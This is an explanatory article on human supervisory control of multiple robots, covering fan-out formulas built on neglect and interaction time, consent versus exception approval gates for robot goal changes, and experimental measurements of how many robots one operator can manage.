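# How many robots one operator can supervise when the robots must ask before changing goals

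## One operator, several robots and a request to change a goal

How many robots one person can supervise depends mainly on how long each robot can work alone and how long the person then needs to correct it. Researchers in human-robot interaction base their estimates on those two times, usually for robots that pursue whatever goal the operator gives them. Some robots can also propose new goals. If they must ask permission before switching, the operator also has to answer each proposal, and with enough robots the requests will arrive faster than one person can answer them.

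### Supervisory control

The operator in this arrangement supervises the robots rather than steering them. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) defines supervisory control as a process in which a person intermittently sends commands to a computer and receives feedback, while the computer runs the task itself. The person plans the task, instructs the computer, watches for errors, steps in when the plan is finished or the computer needs help, and learns from what happened. Similarly, an air traffic controller can handle many aircraft because the pilots on board do the flying. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had already modelled supervisory control for semi-autonomous undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*.

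Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, divide the work of controlling unmanned aircraft into three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next is navigation, which covers waypoints, arrival times and no-fly zones. The outermost is the mission, which involves reading the sensors and deciding how to respond. An operator who has to fly an aircraft by hand has little attention left for the other two loops, so one person can run several aircraft only if automation takes over the flying and the routine navigation.

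A system now in use at the front in Ukraine works roughly this way. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map, the software calculates routes for all the drones and keeps them from colliding, and the operator takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission.

The main motive is that people are scarce and expensive. In 2005, by Mitchell and colleagues' count, a Predator drone needed a crew of three to control it and a support staff many times larger, and the hope was to reverse that ratio. DARPA, the US defence research agency, aimed to have one person command six or more aircraft at once (*Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams*, 2015). In Ukraine the motive is a shortage of soldiers, Mukhina reports in *One pilot, five bombers* (2026). The Ukrainian ministry says its system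 helped one battalion double its cargo deliveries within a month, but the same drones can also fly without GPS through enemy jamming, so group control may not be the only cause. In November 2026 the US Department of War announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

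### A new goal or only a new plan

Suppose an operator sends a drone to photograph every part of a search area. The drone flies round a radio mast in its way and covers the far end first because a headwind is draining its battery. The operator still gets the photographs. Then the camera picks up a vehicle driving out of the area, and the drone proposes to follow it. If it does, it will leave part of the area unphotographed to follow a vehicle that the operator didn't ask it to follow.

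The theory of automated planning distinguishes between changing a plan and changing a goal. In the classical problem, as Aha (2018) describes it in *Goal Reasoning*, a planner takes a starting state, a goal *g* and a model of the available actions, and produces a plan π, a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The agent cannot alter *g*. Flying round the mast replaces only π, while following the vehicle replaces *g*. Aha uses the term "goal reasoning" for what an agent does when it can revise *g*. In the formal model he cites, a function β takes the current state *s* and the current goal *g* and returns a goal *g′*, which may be the old one or a new one. An approval rule applies when *g′* differs from *g*.

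*Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that accompanies soldiers on patrol and makes both kinds of change. The robot can calculate a new route to the same destination if a fallen tree blocks the road. But when the squad reacts to mortar fire, the robot has to work out what its teammates are now trying to do and choose a goal that fits.

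The line between a goal and a plan is less firm than the notation makes it look. If the operator had told the drone to find out who uses the area, following the vehicle would count as a plan. Whether a manoeuvre needs permission therefore depends on how broadly the operator worded the goal. Anyone who writes a rule that robots must ask before changing goals has to decide what counts as the goal, and a narrowly worded goal will produce more questions.

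Researchers also use the term "goal change" differently. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox reserve it for swapping a goal for a different but similar one, and treat selecting a goal from the agent's agenda as a separate operation. A broader definition, which includes any switch in what the robot is trying to achieve, is more useful for counting an operator's work because the operator has to judge every switch.

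### How a robot comes to propose a goal

The simplest well-developed account is goal-driven autonomy, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) presented in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*. Its planner produces a plan and a set of expectations about what the world should look like after each action. While the robot carries out the plan, it goes through four steps, which for the survey drone might run as follows.

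1. Detect a discrepancy. At this point in the survey the drone's expectations include an empty track, and the camera shows a moving vehicle.
2. Explain it. The software looks for a cause that would account for the observation. Perhaps this is farm traffic, or perhaps somebody is leaving the site in a hurry.
3. Formulate a goal. From the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state, the software generates a candidate: keep the vehicle in view.
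4. Choose among goals. The candidate joins the goals already pending (finish the survey, fly home), and a goal manager picks the one that the planner will work on next.

The model does not prescribe an algorithm for any of these steps, and the early ones can be crude. Aha describes a small underwater vehicle whose software formulated goals from a simple set of rules. Its task was to reach a starting point, survey a region of seabed and return. The experimenters then simulated an unexpected surface vessel. When the software detected only engine noise, it registered a discrepancy, attributed it to a vessel within range and continued the survey. When it detected sonar pings, it inferred that a hostile vessel was searching for the vehicle and set a new, high-priority goal of retreating to a "safe point". When the pings stopped, the vehicle resumed its survey. It responded correctly in all 25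 simulated trials and all six trials in the water.

That is decent evidence that the four steps can run on a real vehicle's modest computer. The designers had decided beforehand that the vehicle should respond to a ping by retreating, so the evidence is weak on how well such a vehicle would choose goals. The vehicle also dropped the survey without asking anyone.

Aha's second example bears more directly on an operator's workload. His group built software to control drones that act as wingmen to a human pilot in simulated air combat. It checks for conditions including incoming missiles, low fuel, flanking enemies, failed predictions and tempting new targets. The group compared it with a version whose discrepancy detector detected only incoming missiles. The full version won more often and changed goals about five times as frequently.

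In that system the software could switch goals on its own, and fighter pilots who led one to three of these drones in a simulator reported that their workload fell. If every switch had needed a pilot's approval, the better detector would have led to roughly five times as many requests. How often a robot asks therefore depends partly on the robot. Better sensors and a longer list of things to notice can make it more capable, but if it must ask before changing goals, they can also add to the operator's workload.

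### Consent, exception and blocking requests

An approval rule puts a gate between the fourth step and the planner. After picking a goal, the robot asks for permission to adopt it by sending an approval request. What happens next depends on the kind of gate.

Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Mitchell and colleagues place management by consent at level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. They place management by exception at level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out.

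Consent and exception look alike while the operator is paying attention, but they differ when the operator is busy with another robot. Under consent, the drone keeps its current goal until the operator approves the change, so the vehicle may drive out of sight while the drone waits. Under exception, the drone changes its goal unless the operator objects in time. With a veto window of 20 seconds, for example, it starts following the vehicle after 20 seconds even if nobody has looked at the screen.

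Management by consent keeps the decision with the operator, who must approve or reject every request. Cummings and colleagues warn that this can overload the operator, especially with several aircraft. They also have reservations about management by exception for military command, because people who only have to object tend to stop checking.

The choice of consent does not determine what the robot does while it waits. A request is blocking if the robot stands idle until the operator answers. The survey drone's request need not be blocking, because the drone can keep photographing, and if the answer is slow it loses only the chance to follow the vehicle. But if smoke has covered the whole search area and the drone proposes to search the next valley instead, it has nothing useful left to do under the old goal, so all the time it spends waiting is lost.

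Mitchell and colleagues considered cases like the second. They named the need to clarify a goal, along with outright system failure, as an event that can suddenly reduce a vehicle's performance and leave it needing help at once. They also expected that as an operator's workload approached saturation, vehicles would wait longer and longer for attention, including for changes of goal.

### The operator who is not always there

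Requiring an operator to approve a robot's goal changes fits poorly with one argument for letting robots choose goals. Aha describes the environments in which goal reasoning is worth having, and one of his conditions is that the operator is available only intermittently or not at all. He reasons that an operator who was always available could control the agent continuously, so the agent would not need to manage itself. He adds in a footnote that goal reasoning can still be useful with an operator present, but the case for it is strongest when the operator is out of reach. His clearest example is underwater vehicles, which may be out of contact for weeks.

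Under a consent rule, every goal change must wait for that same operator. The robot can form new goals because an operator may not be available to supply them, but it cannot act on a new goal until an operator is available to approve it.

A busy operator is only partly comparable to the crew of a submerged vehicle, who cannot be reached. The waiting robot is in the same position in both cases while the wait lasts, but an operator supervising eight drones from a console will get to the request shortly. How soon depends on how many robots the operator has and how often they ask, and designers can change both. Whether consent is workable with a busy operator therefore depends on the operator's load, which can be quantified.

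Dropping the approval rule would also remove the tension, but there are good reasons for the rule. Aha himself calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and wants guarantees that any new objective an agent adopts will fit what the operator intended, whether or not the operator is watching. He reports that most existing agents of this kind compromise by sticking to their commands while the operator can be consulted and considering other objectives, within the operator's intent, only when nobody is available.

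DARPA's programme for collaborating aircraft had a similar outcome. Under the 2015 plan, the aircraft would present recommendations to a single supervisor, who would approve them, disapprove them or tell the team to collect more data. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes tests with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones, initially supervised by a human commander. When communications failed, the aircraft kept following the intent of the mission plan without live human direction, even against targets that appeared during the mission.

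This is a reasonable way to handle a broken radio link, but it helps much less when the operator is overloaded. If a robot treats a busy operator as absent and proceeds on its own, it has moved from consent to something close to exception, just when the operator is least able to notice a bad choice. Otherwise, the robot has to wait until the operator can get to its request.

### An example robot

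To calculate how long that turn takes, we can use an invented example in which each robot runs on its own for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention before it can run again. One cycle lasts 300 seconds, so each robot takes a tenth of the operator's time.

If one operator supervises six of these robots, and no two ever need attention at the same moment, five of them take up 150 seconds of every 300. The operator is therefore unavailable to the sixth half the time, even before any robot proposes a goal.

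The same two numbers give a first estimate of fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working effectively at once. This estimate is too high because several robots can need attention at the same moment and operators do not always notice immediately. If we add the time spent on approval requests to the routine 30 seconds, we can calculate how long a request waits and how many robots it takes for the queue to keep growing.

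## The fan-out formula

The first estimate of fan-out for the example robot is ten. It comes from a formula with only two inputs, neglect time and interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich derived the formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), starting from the behaviour of a single unattended robot.

### From a falling curve to a neglect time

Olsen and Goodrich hypothesised that a given robot doing a given kind of task loses effectiveness in a characteristic way the longer its operator neglects it. The neglect curve plots that decline. For a robot driving towards a target, effectiveness could be the speed at which it closes the distance.

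Their example is a robot in a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a compass direction, and it drives until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. On any one trip, the curve is a step that drops from full speed to zero. The distance to the next obstacle varies, so the average over many trips slopes downwards. A bigger field with the same density of obstacles has the same curve. If the obstacles are closer together, the curve falls sooner.

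The designer chooses the lowest acceptable effectiveness, and neglect time (NT) is how long the curve takes to fall to that threshold. A designer who accepts worse performance therefore gets a longer neglect time from the same robot. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* (2003), for example, Crandall and Goodrich set the threshold at half the robot's peak performance. The example robot's 270 seconds also depend on some standard of acceptable work.

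Current effectiveness can also be misleading, because a robot speeding into a dead end scores well until it has to back out. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often noticed such problems before the robot detected them and stepped in early, and that users who distrusted a robot left it alone for less time. They therefore suggested a second measure of neglect tolerance, the time from one instruction until the robot either falls below the threshold or gets a new instruction. This measure describes real use better, but it depends on the user as well as the robot. Later experiments use a similar quantity, activity time.

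### Attention demand, free time and fan-out

The other input is what it takes to get the robot going again. Olsen and Goodrich call this interaction effort, and later work calls it interaction time (IT). They chose the vaguer term because most of the work of an interaction is mental, and without "mind probe" technology an observer can't tell whether a user is thinking about the robot or daydreaming. They were content with a unitless measure that could only rank interfaces against each other. But to calculate with the formula, both inputs must be in the same units, in practice seconds.

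Robot attention demand is the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

attention demand = IT / (NT + IT)

For the example robot this is 30 / (270 + 30), or 0.1. For a car it is close to 1, because the driver can hardly look away. The remainder is free time:

free time = 1 − attention demand

The operator of one example robot has 0.9 of the time free. If the operator spends all of it on identical robots, the number of robots is the inverse of the attention demand:

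fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (NT + IT) / IT = 1 + NT / IT

That gives 300 / 30, or ten robots. The last form of the equation is the easiest to picture. While one robot runs for 270 seconds, the operator can attend to nine others for 30 seconds each, which makes ten robots in total.

Olsen and Goodrich also used the equations to estimate interaction effort, which is hard to observe. An experimenter can measure neglect time, count how many robots a person keeps going, and then solve for the effort: IT = NT / (fan-out − 1). For the example robot, this gives 270 / 9 = 30 seconds.

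Attention demand can also serve as a rough measure of workload. *Plan or not*, a 2014 study of a search-and-rescue task, used it this way and reported a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. These values correspond to attention demands of about 43% and 60%.

Researchers still use the formula to decide how many robots to put in an experiment. *FleetScape* (2026) presents an interface for supervising drones that inspect buildings. Each drone needed the operator about once every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds on average, and dividing one by the other gave a fan-out of about 10.6. The researchers accordingly tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. (They did not add one, and had no need to: they derived the 263 seconds from the number of events per session, so it already covers the whole cycle.)

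These drones are close to the invented robot, but the length of an interaction varies widely around the average of 24.8 seconds. About half of the expected interactions were take-offs after charging, which took about 5 seconds each. A quarter were route changes, which took about 51 seconds each and made up roughly half of the operator's total interaction time. The remaining quarter were periods of manual control. An operator who has just started changing a route is therefore unavailable for much longer than the average.

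### Changing one time without changing the other

Fan-out depends only on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, so halving the example robot's interaction time has the same effect as doubling its neglect time. If a better interface cuts the interaction time to 15 seconds, fan-out becomes 285 / 15, or 19. If better autonomy instead raises the neglect time to 540 seconds, fan-out becomes 570 / 30, which is also 19.

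The operator would notice a difference, however, because at full load the first change means switching robots every 15 seconds and the second every 30. Olsen and Goodrich break an interaction into four parts: choosing a robot, grasping its situation, planning what it should do and expressing that plan through the controls. A better control panel makes the plan quicker to express but does little to help the operator grasp the situation. They suspected that having to grasp each new robot's situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

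They also expected both the choosing and the grasping to take longer as the team grows. If so, interaction time depends on the number of robots, which is what the formula is meant to calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that every robot after the first adds one second to each interaction. With ten robots, an interaction would last 39 seconds, and the formula would then allow fewer than eight. The largest team that the formula allows at that team's own interaction time is eight robots, with interactions of 37 seconds.

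Neglect time can also change with team size. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, had twelve people supervise teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Interaction times barely changed, but neglect times were much longer in the larger teams. People with only two robots gave them more attention than they needed, which shortened the neglect times, and robots in larger teams had further to travel. As a result, the formula's predicted fan-out rose almost in step with the size of the team used for the measurements.

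### Why a longer neglect time may not help

The robot's design also links the two times. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts a description of the world and of the desired behaviour in predicate logic, a formal language for stating facts and rules. It might work alone for a long time, but somebody has to write the logic. If the example robot could run for 900 seconds on instructions that took 180 seconds to compose, the operator could leave it alone more than three times as long, yet fan-out would fall from ten to six. Engineers who keep reprogramming an "autonomous" robot face a similar trade-off, since reprogramming is also interaction.

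Slowing the robot down is an easier way to increase its neglect time. At half speed, it takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time doubles. This doesn't make the robot more useful unless the task benefits from slower travel, as it might if the robot were there to study the rocks and trees on the way.

The table illustrates how these cases compare. The last column is the number of robots running at any moment multiplied by their speed, assuming that the team is as large as fan-out allows, no robot ever waits, and a robot does nothing useful while the operator attends to it.

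| Version of the example robot | NT (s) | IT (s) | Fan-out | Work done, in full-speed robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 270 | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Faster interface | 270 | 15 | 19 | 18 |
| Better autonomy | 540 | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| Half speed | 540 | 30 | 19 | 9 |
| Elaborate instructions | 900 | 180 | 6 | 5 |

Nineteen slow robots do the same work as ten fast ones, but you have to buy nine more of them. Even a real gain in fan-out may be of no use if there isn't enough work for the extra robots. If there are only two targets to reach, for example, a third robot adds nothing, which Olsen and Goodrich call task saturation.

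### Measuring the two times by distracting the operator

An operator with one robot and nothing else to do has little reason to neglect it, so its neglect curve is hard to observe. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) addressed this problem in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* by giving people other work. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes. Some steered with a joystick, some gave one instruction per junction ("turn left at the next intersection") and some laid out a series of waypoints.

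When a student finished with a robot, the computer blocked access to it for a random period, from 10 to 60 seconds for the waypoint robots and from 5 to 30 for the junction robots. Meanwhile, the student guided a second robot or did two-digit sums. Students using the joystick had little incentive to give up control, so the software ended each turn after ten seconds, as Crandall and Goodrich explain in their earlier paper.

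Throughout, the software recorded how fast each robot was approaching its goal, as a fraction of the best possible rate. Averaging these records produced one curve for the decline during neglect and another for the recovery after the student returned. Recovery was delayed while the student worked out where the robot was and what it was doing, and performance could keep falling in the meantime. An operator who wants to keep a robot's performance above a given threshold therefore has to return before it falls that far. Once the experimenters had picked a threshold, they could get both NT and IT from the two curves.

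After 30 seconds alone in a moderately complex maze, a waypoint robot was still working at about 40% of capacity, while the other two kinds were at or near zero. The waypoint robot was usually the better choice in the simulator. The researchers then repeated the test with eight users and a real robot in a condemned building, with Tetris as the distraction. The waypoint robot's performance again held up better under neglect, but this time the junction robot's peak performance was higher. The real robot could not always locate itself exactly, so some waypoints were in the wrong place. The method still worked on real hardware, but the times from the simulator did not apply there.

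### Mixed teams

This approach lets researchers combine measurements of single robots to assess a team that nobody has built. For identical robots, the fan-out equation is enough. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, had used a simpler condition, that the robots' attention demands must not add up to more than 1.

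The two tests give the same result when the robots are identical but can give different results when they are not. Suppose the example robot is paired with one that runs for 20 seconds and then needs 5 seconds of attention. Their attention demands are 0.1 and 0.2, which leaves the operator free 70% of the time, so the team passes the addition test. It fails the stricter test because each interaction with the example robot lasts 30 seconds, which is longer than the other robot's 20-second neglect time.

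To test whether such calculations predict real performance, the researchers measured the curves of two kinds of robot with 13 people. One kind took directions at each junction, and the other found its own way to a region the operator marked. For every team of three, the researchers searched for the thresholds that would give the best total performance without overloading the operator, then converted the result into a predicted completion time. Another 24 people then ran those teams until they had collected nine goals.

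Predicted and observed times were mostly close. The large errors came in complex worlds, where teams with two or three junction robots finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had stopped trying to serve every robot. They parked the robots in different regions and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, but the model assumed that the robots' tasks were independent. Still, the predicted ranking of the teams was almost identical to the observed one. This is decent support for using the two times to choose between designs, but weaker support for any particular fan-out, especially one as high as ten, since these teams had only three robots.

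### Seconds and decisions

The formula includes only time, not how well the operator decides. Thirty seconds spent sending a drone back to work after a battery change raise attention demand as much as thirty seconds spent deciding whether it should abandon a survey to follow a vehicle, even though the second decision is harder and a mistake could be much more serious.

Crandall and Cummings note that shorter interactions aren't always more efficient, so they propose measuring how well the robot performs while the operator attends to it, as well as how long the interaction lasts. This would catch a hasty instruction that sends a robot the wrong way, if the robot's performance suffers soon enough. It might miss a badly chosen goal entirely, because the robot could pursue that goal very efficiently.

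The formula doesn't distinguish between an operator who saves time with a much better interface and one who saves it by accepting whatever the robot suggests, which is a serious gap for robots that need approval. If the example robot's operator cut each interaction from 30 seconds to 5 by accepting every suggestion, the calculated fan-out would rise from 10 to 55.

### Who waits for whom

The formula also relies on averages and assumes perfect timing. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo explain that the operator is assumed to turn to a robot exactly when its performance reaches the lower threshold and leave it exactly when it reaches an upper one. They call this a severe limitation, since real operators linger over one robot and arrive late at the next.

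Researchers divide fan-out models into two families because the effect of a late response depends on the robot. A ground robot that has stopped at a rock can usually wait for the operator, but a drone that is about to run out of battery can't. In "pigeon-hole" models, the human must always be available when a robot needs attention, so all the interactions have to fit into the other robots' neglect times. In "scheduling" models, a robot can wait, and the important factors are how long the robots wait and in what order the operator takes them.

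Mau and Dolan treat supervision as a scheduling problem in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2006). They point out that actual times vary around their averages, so several robots can need help at once, and the order in which the operator helps them then affects total downtime. If one robot needs 10 minutes of help and another needs 5, total downtime is 25 minutes if the operator helps the slower case first and 20 if the operator helps the quicker one first. Their method assumes that all tasks have equal priority, so it too leaves out how important a decision is.

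*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measures single robots that practise a task and occasionally need a person to step in. It estimates that ten of them would keep one operator busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. By the same arithmetic, a fully occupied operator could supervise roughly 30 to 120 robots. But the paper cautions that these averages don't limit how many robots may need help at once or how long they may wait, and nobody ran the ten robots together.

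The choice of model also explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Crandall and colleagues describe fan-out as an upper bound on the number of robots, while Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, concludes that in practice it is a lower bound on the maximum team size. The two claims refer to different maximums. The ten robots in the example would keep the operator constantly busy only if they needed attention in perfect rotation. In reality, two will sometimes need it at once and at other times none will, which leaves idle time that an eleventh robot could use. If the robots can safely wait, adding the eleventh gets some extra work done, though all of them wait longer. But even ten is too many if a robot cannot safely wait, since another may already need the operator.

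## Experiments that measured fan-out

To test a formula that predicts one person can supervise ten robots, an experimenter has to put someone in charge of several robots and count how many keep working. Olsen and Wood (2004) did this in *Fan-out* with simulated robots in a maze. They wanted to compare three kinds of robot with identical controls, which they estimated would have required 15 real robots.

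Players had to get a robot to every target in a randomly generated maze as quickly as possible. They directed each robot by dragging its goal marker, a small square, to where the robot should go. The "simple" robot drove straight at its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles and kept going as long as some nearby move would bring it closer to the goal, so it got trapped in dead ends. The "plan" robot detected every obstacle within a fixed radius and planned a route around them, which kept it out of small dead ends but not large ones.

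Olsen and Wood followed Olsen and Goodrich's proposal to solve the equation for interaction time instead of trying to observe it. The three robots had identical controls, so the calculated interaction time should be the same for all of them if the equation holds.

### Activity time instead of neglect time

The experimenters first measured neglect time without a user. They placed a robot and its goal at random in the maze and timed the robot until it arrived or got stuck. The results didn't fit the equation, and videotapes of people using the robots showed why. Users redirected robots before they reached a dead end, and chose nearby goals when they didn't trust a robot to reach distant ones. The measured neglect times were therefore much longer than those in actual use.

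Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. The equation became:

fan-out = AT / IT

A robot can be active while its user is attending to it, so activity time and neglect time differ by the overlap. If *O* is the share of the interaction during which the robot is also working, then:

AT = *O* × IT + NT

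A car moves nearly all the time that its driver is steering, so *O* is close to 1. A factory robot stands still while somebody sets it up, so *O* is 0, but it may then run for months. Substituting *O* into the new equation gives a fan-out of *O* + NT / IT, which equals the old formula with full overlap and is one robot lower with no overlap. If the example robot does nothing useful during its 30 seconds of attention, its fan-out is 270 / 30, or nine, because only nine of the operator's ten robots are working at any moment.

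Activity time was easy to measure in the maze, where a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal. Olsen and Wood admit that it is harder to measure for a more intelligent robot, which may have to retreat from a threat before it can advance.

### Two ways to count robots

The obvious way to measure fan-out is to keep adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. Olsen and Wood call that point the fan-out plateau. This method measures what people care about, but it takes a lot of time. If the plateau might lie anywhere between 4 and 12 robots, the experimenter has to test every team size in that range, with many runs at each size because people and mazes vary. A realistic task can take from 20 minutes to several hours.

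Their easier method was to give each player far more robots than anyone could use and record the average number that were active. The surplus robots clutter the screen and take some attention, so the average only estimates fan-out, but the researchers thought it good enough for comparing designs.

Either method can go wrong if there isn't enough work for all the robots, a problem called task saturation. In the early tests every robot started in the same corner of the maze, so the edge of the explored area soon became crowded, and players concentrated on the robots in front instead of bringing up the ones behind. Olsen and Wood fixed this by spreading the robots around the edge of the maze. They also hid each part of the maze until a robot had visited it, because players who could see all the targets ran out of work sooner. Still, the number of active robots fell towards the end of a run as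 fewer targets remained. A low average can therefore mean either that the operator had reached a limit or that the work was running out. Whetten and colleagues later identified task saturation as a limit on teams with several operators as well.

Some of the paid students in the early tests were also poorly motivated, and the videotapes showed that many could have handled more robots than they did. Olsen and Wood switched to races, with eight people in a room at identical workstations and cash prizes for the top three in each race. Fan-out rose considerably and varied less from person to person.

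### What the races showed

Each player had 18 robots and ten targets. In the first competition, obstacles filled 35% of the maze, and eight people ran eight races each. In the second, obstacles filled 22%. The third used 35% again but lowered the screen resolution from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600, so players had to scroll to see the whole maze. Olsen and Wood calculated interaction effort by dividing activity time by fan-out, and treated the result as a unitless score.

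| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35%, small screen | Effort, 35% obstacles | Effort, 22% obstacles | Effort, 35%, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 | 3.06 | 2.88 | 4.48 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 | 2.77 | 3.38 | 3.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 | 2.88 | 2.69 | 3.63 |

Better autonomy greatly increased fan-out. In the denser maze, players kept about three and a half times as many plan robots going as simple ones. With fewer obstacles, the plan robot's average activity time rose from 14.42 to 24.18 and its fan-out from 5.11 to 9.09, half the available fleet. Effort stayed near 3 in both competitions, with no statistically significant difference between the robots, and Olsen and Wood took this as support for the equation.

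The effort score is weaker support than it looks, because it is just the average time between commands. Average activity time is the total robot activity in a race divided by the number of commands. Fan-out, the average number of active robots, is the same total divided by the length of the race. Dividing activity time by fan-out therefore gives the length of the race divided by the number of commands. An effort near 3 means that people gave commands at much the same pace whichever robots they had. This is a useful finding, but the time between commands includes any time the player spent daydreaming, which is presumably why the unmotivated students distorted the early results.

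The score is also fairly noisy. The small screen raised effort by 46% for the simple robot, 25% for the bounce robot and 26% for the plan robot, as expected of a worse interface. But effort for the bounce robot was also 22% higher in the thinner maze than in the denser one, with the same interface. A designer would want more than eight players before choosing between two control panels based on a 25% difference.

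### The cost of watching and switching

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into much the same four parts as Olsen and Goodrich: robot monitoring and selection, context switching (understanding the next robot's situation), problem solving and command expression. Ordinary desktop software mostly involves only the last two. In Olsen and Wood's experience with several robots, entering the command was a minor part of the total interaction time.

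If monitoring and context switching take longer with more robots, effort should rise with fan-out. A fourth competition tested this by changing the robots' speed, which alters their activity time but not their intelligence or interface. As the bounce robot's speed rose from 3 to 15, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute the drop in effort to players spending less time on monitoring and context switching when they had fewer active robots. If so, those two activities account for at least a quarter of the effort at the lowest speed. However, faster robots may also have made the players hurry, which would shrink the gap between commands too.

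The plan robots complicate this explanation. Players in the thinner maze had nine of them active on average, but effort was only 2.69, the lowest figure in the first three competitions. Olsen and Wood note that smarter robots take over some of the problem solving. Effort may therefore have stayed nearly constant because players spent more time watching robots and less time working out routes for them, and the two changes happened to cancel out. A robot that saves its operator no thinking would not reduce the time spent working out routes.

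The equation also failed when fan-out was very low. At their highest speed, simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, meaning players couldn't keep even one moving all the time, and effort rose to 3.67. Simple robots on the small screen, with a fan-out of 1.12, had the highest effort. Olsen and Wood saw that those players were busy entering commands for one robot and did very little planning, so they were driving it rather than supervising it.

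### Where performance levelled off

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, looked directly for the plateau. Neglect times in this study grew with team size. Each participant completed six eight-minute sessions with teams of two to eight robots. They had to fetch objects from an unmapped maze and get every robot out before the session ended, losing a point for each robot left inside. To pick up an object, a participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something in a video feed.

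Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects on average. The number rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off at about three more than teams of two collected. These counts somewhat understate the gain, because Crandall and Cummings found that larger teams fetched more objects from deep in the maze. But teams of six and eight also lost noticeably more robots than teams of two and four, because participants misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long a city would take to find, or sent too many robots in near the end. From both results, Crandall and Cummings put the real fan-out between four and six, with the best size in that range depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

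The next table gives their average times. The last two columns, calculated from those averages, show the formula's prediction and the number of robots that were either working or receiving attention at a typical moment.

| Robots in team | IT (s) | NT (s) | Waiting (s) | Predicted fan-out | Robots working or attended to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.19 | 22.26 | 8.71 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16.86 | 36.63 | 26.88 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
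| 6 | 15.82 | 44.67 | 45.03 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 15.74 | 52.22 | 67.58 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

(The paper itself puts the prediction from the two-robot sessions at 2.45.)

Testing only teams of two would have suggested a limit of about two robots. Olsen and Wood's count of active robots has the same weakness, because the count can't exceed the team size. It gave a reasonable figure, about four, only when participants had eight robots. A version of the formula that includes waiting time gave steadier predictions, but they were all too low. Crandall and colleagues' performance-based method predicted three robots from most team sizes and five from teams of six.

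Crandall and Cummings had more success with a simulation that used the full range of observed behaviour, including how operators chose which robot to help, instead of averages. It predicted the number of objects collected fairly well for team sizes close to the one measured, and less well for sizes further away. Choosing the right robot mattered, and participants got worse at it as the team grew.

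The city task is the closest thing in these experiments to an approval decision, because the robot could not continue until a person made a judgement. Several participants thought their score depended mostly on how quickly they could find the cities, and those who found them faster did tend to score higher. Crandall and Cummings therefore suggest helping operators with that step, for example with automated target recognition.

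They also suggest giving the robots "the ability to create their own goals". In teams of eight, a robot typically took about 52 seconds to drive to the place its operator had chosen, then waited more than a minute for the next instruction. A robot that could choose its own next destination would not need to wait. But if it had to get that destination approved, it would still have to wait for the operator, and would save only the difference between the time the operator needs to think of a goal and the time needed to judge one.

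### What the robot can do and what the operator believes

The formula's prediction was too low for Crandall and Cummings' small teams, where people attended to robots that didn't need them. Critics more often say such predictions are too high. For the inspection drones in *FleetScape*, the calculation had given about 10.6. In the test, six professional pilots could control 5 to 10 drones and still keep track of the situation. With more drones, they resorted to reacting to problems as they came up. Ten is therefore at the top of the workable range, although six pilots are too few to determine the limit precisely.

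Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, attribute the overestimates to neglect time, which conflates how long a robot can work by itself with how long the human thinks it can. In their model, the robot's real ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and the fan-out a person achieves falls further below that bound as their estimate of the robot's ability becomes less accurate. In their study, the new model predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, both of which overestimated it.

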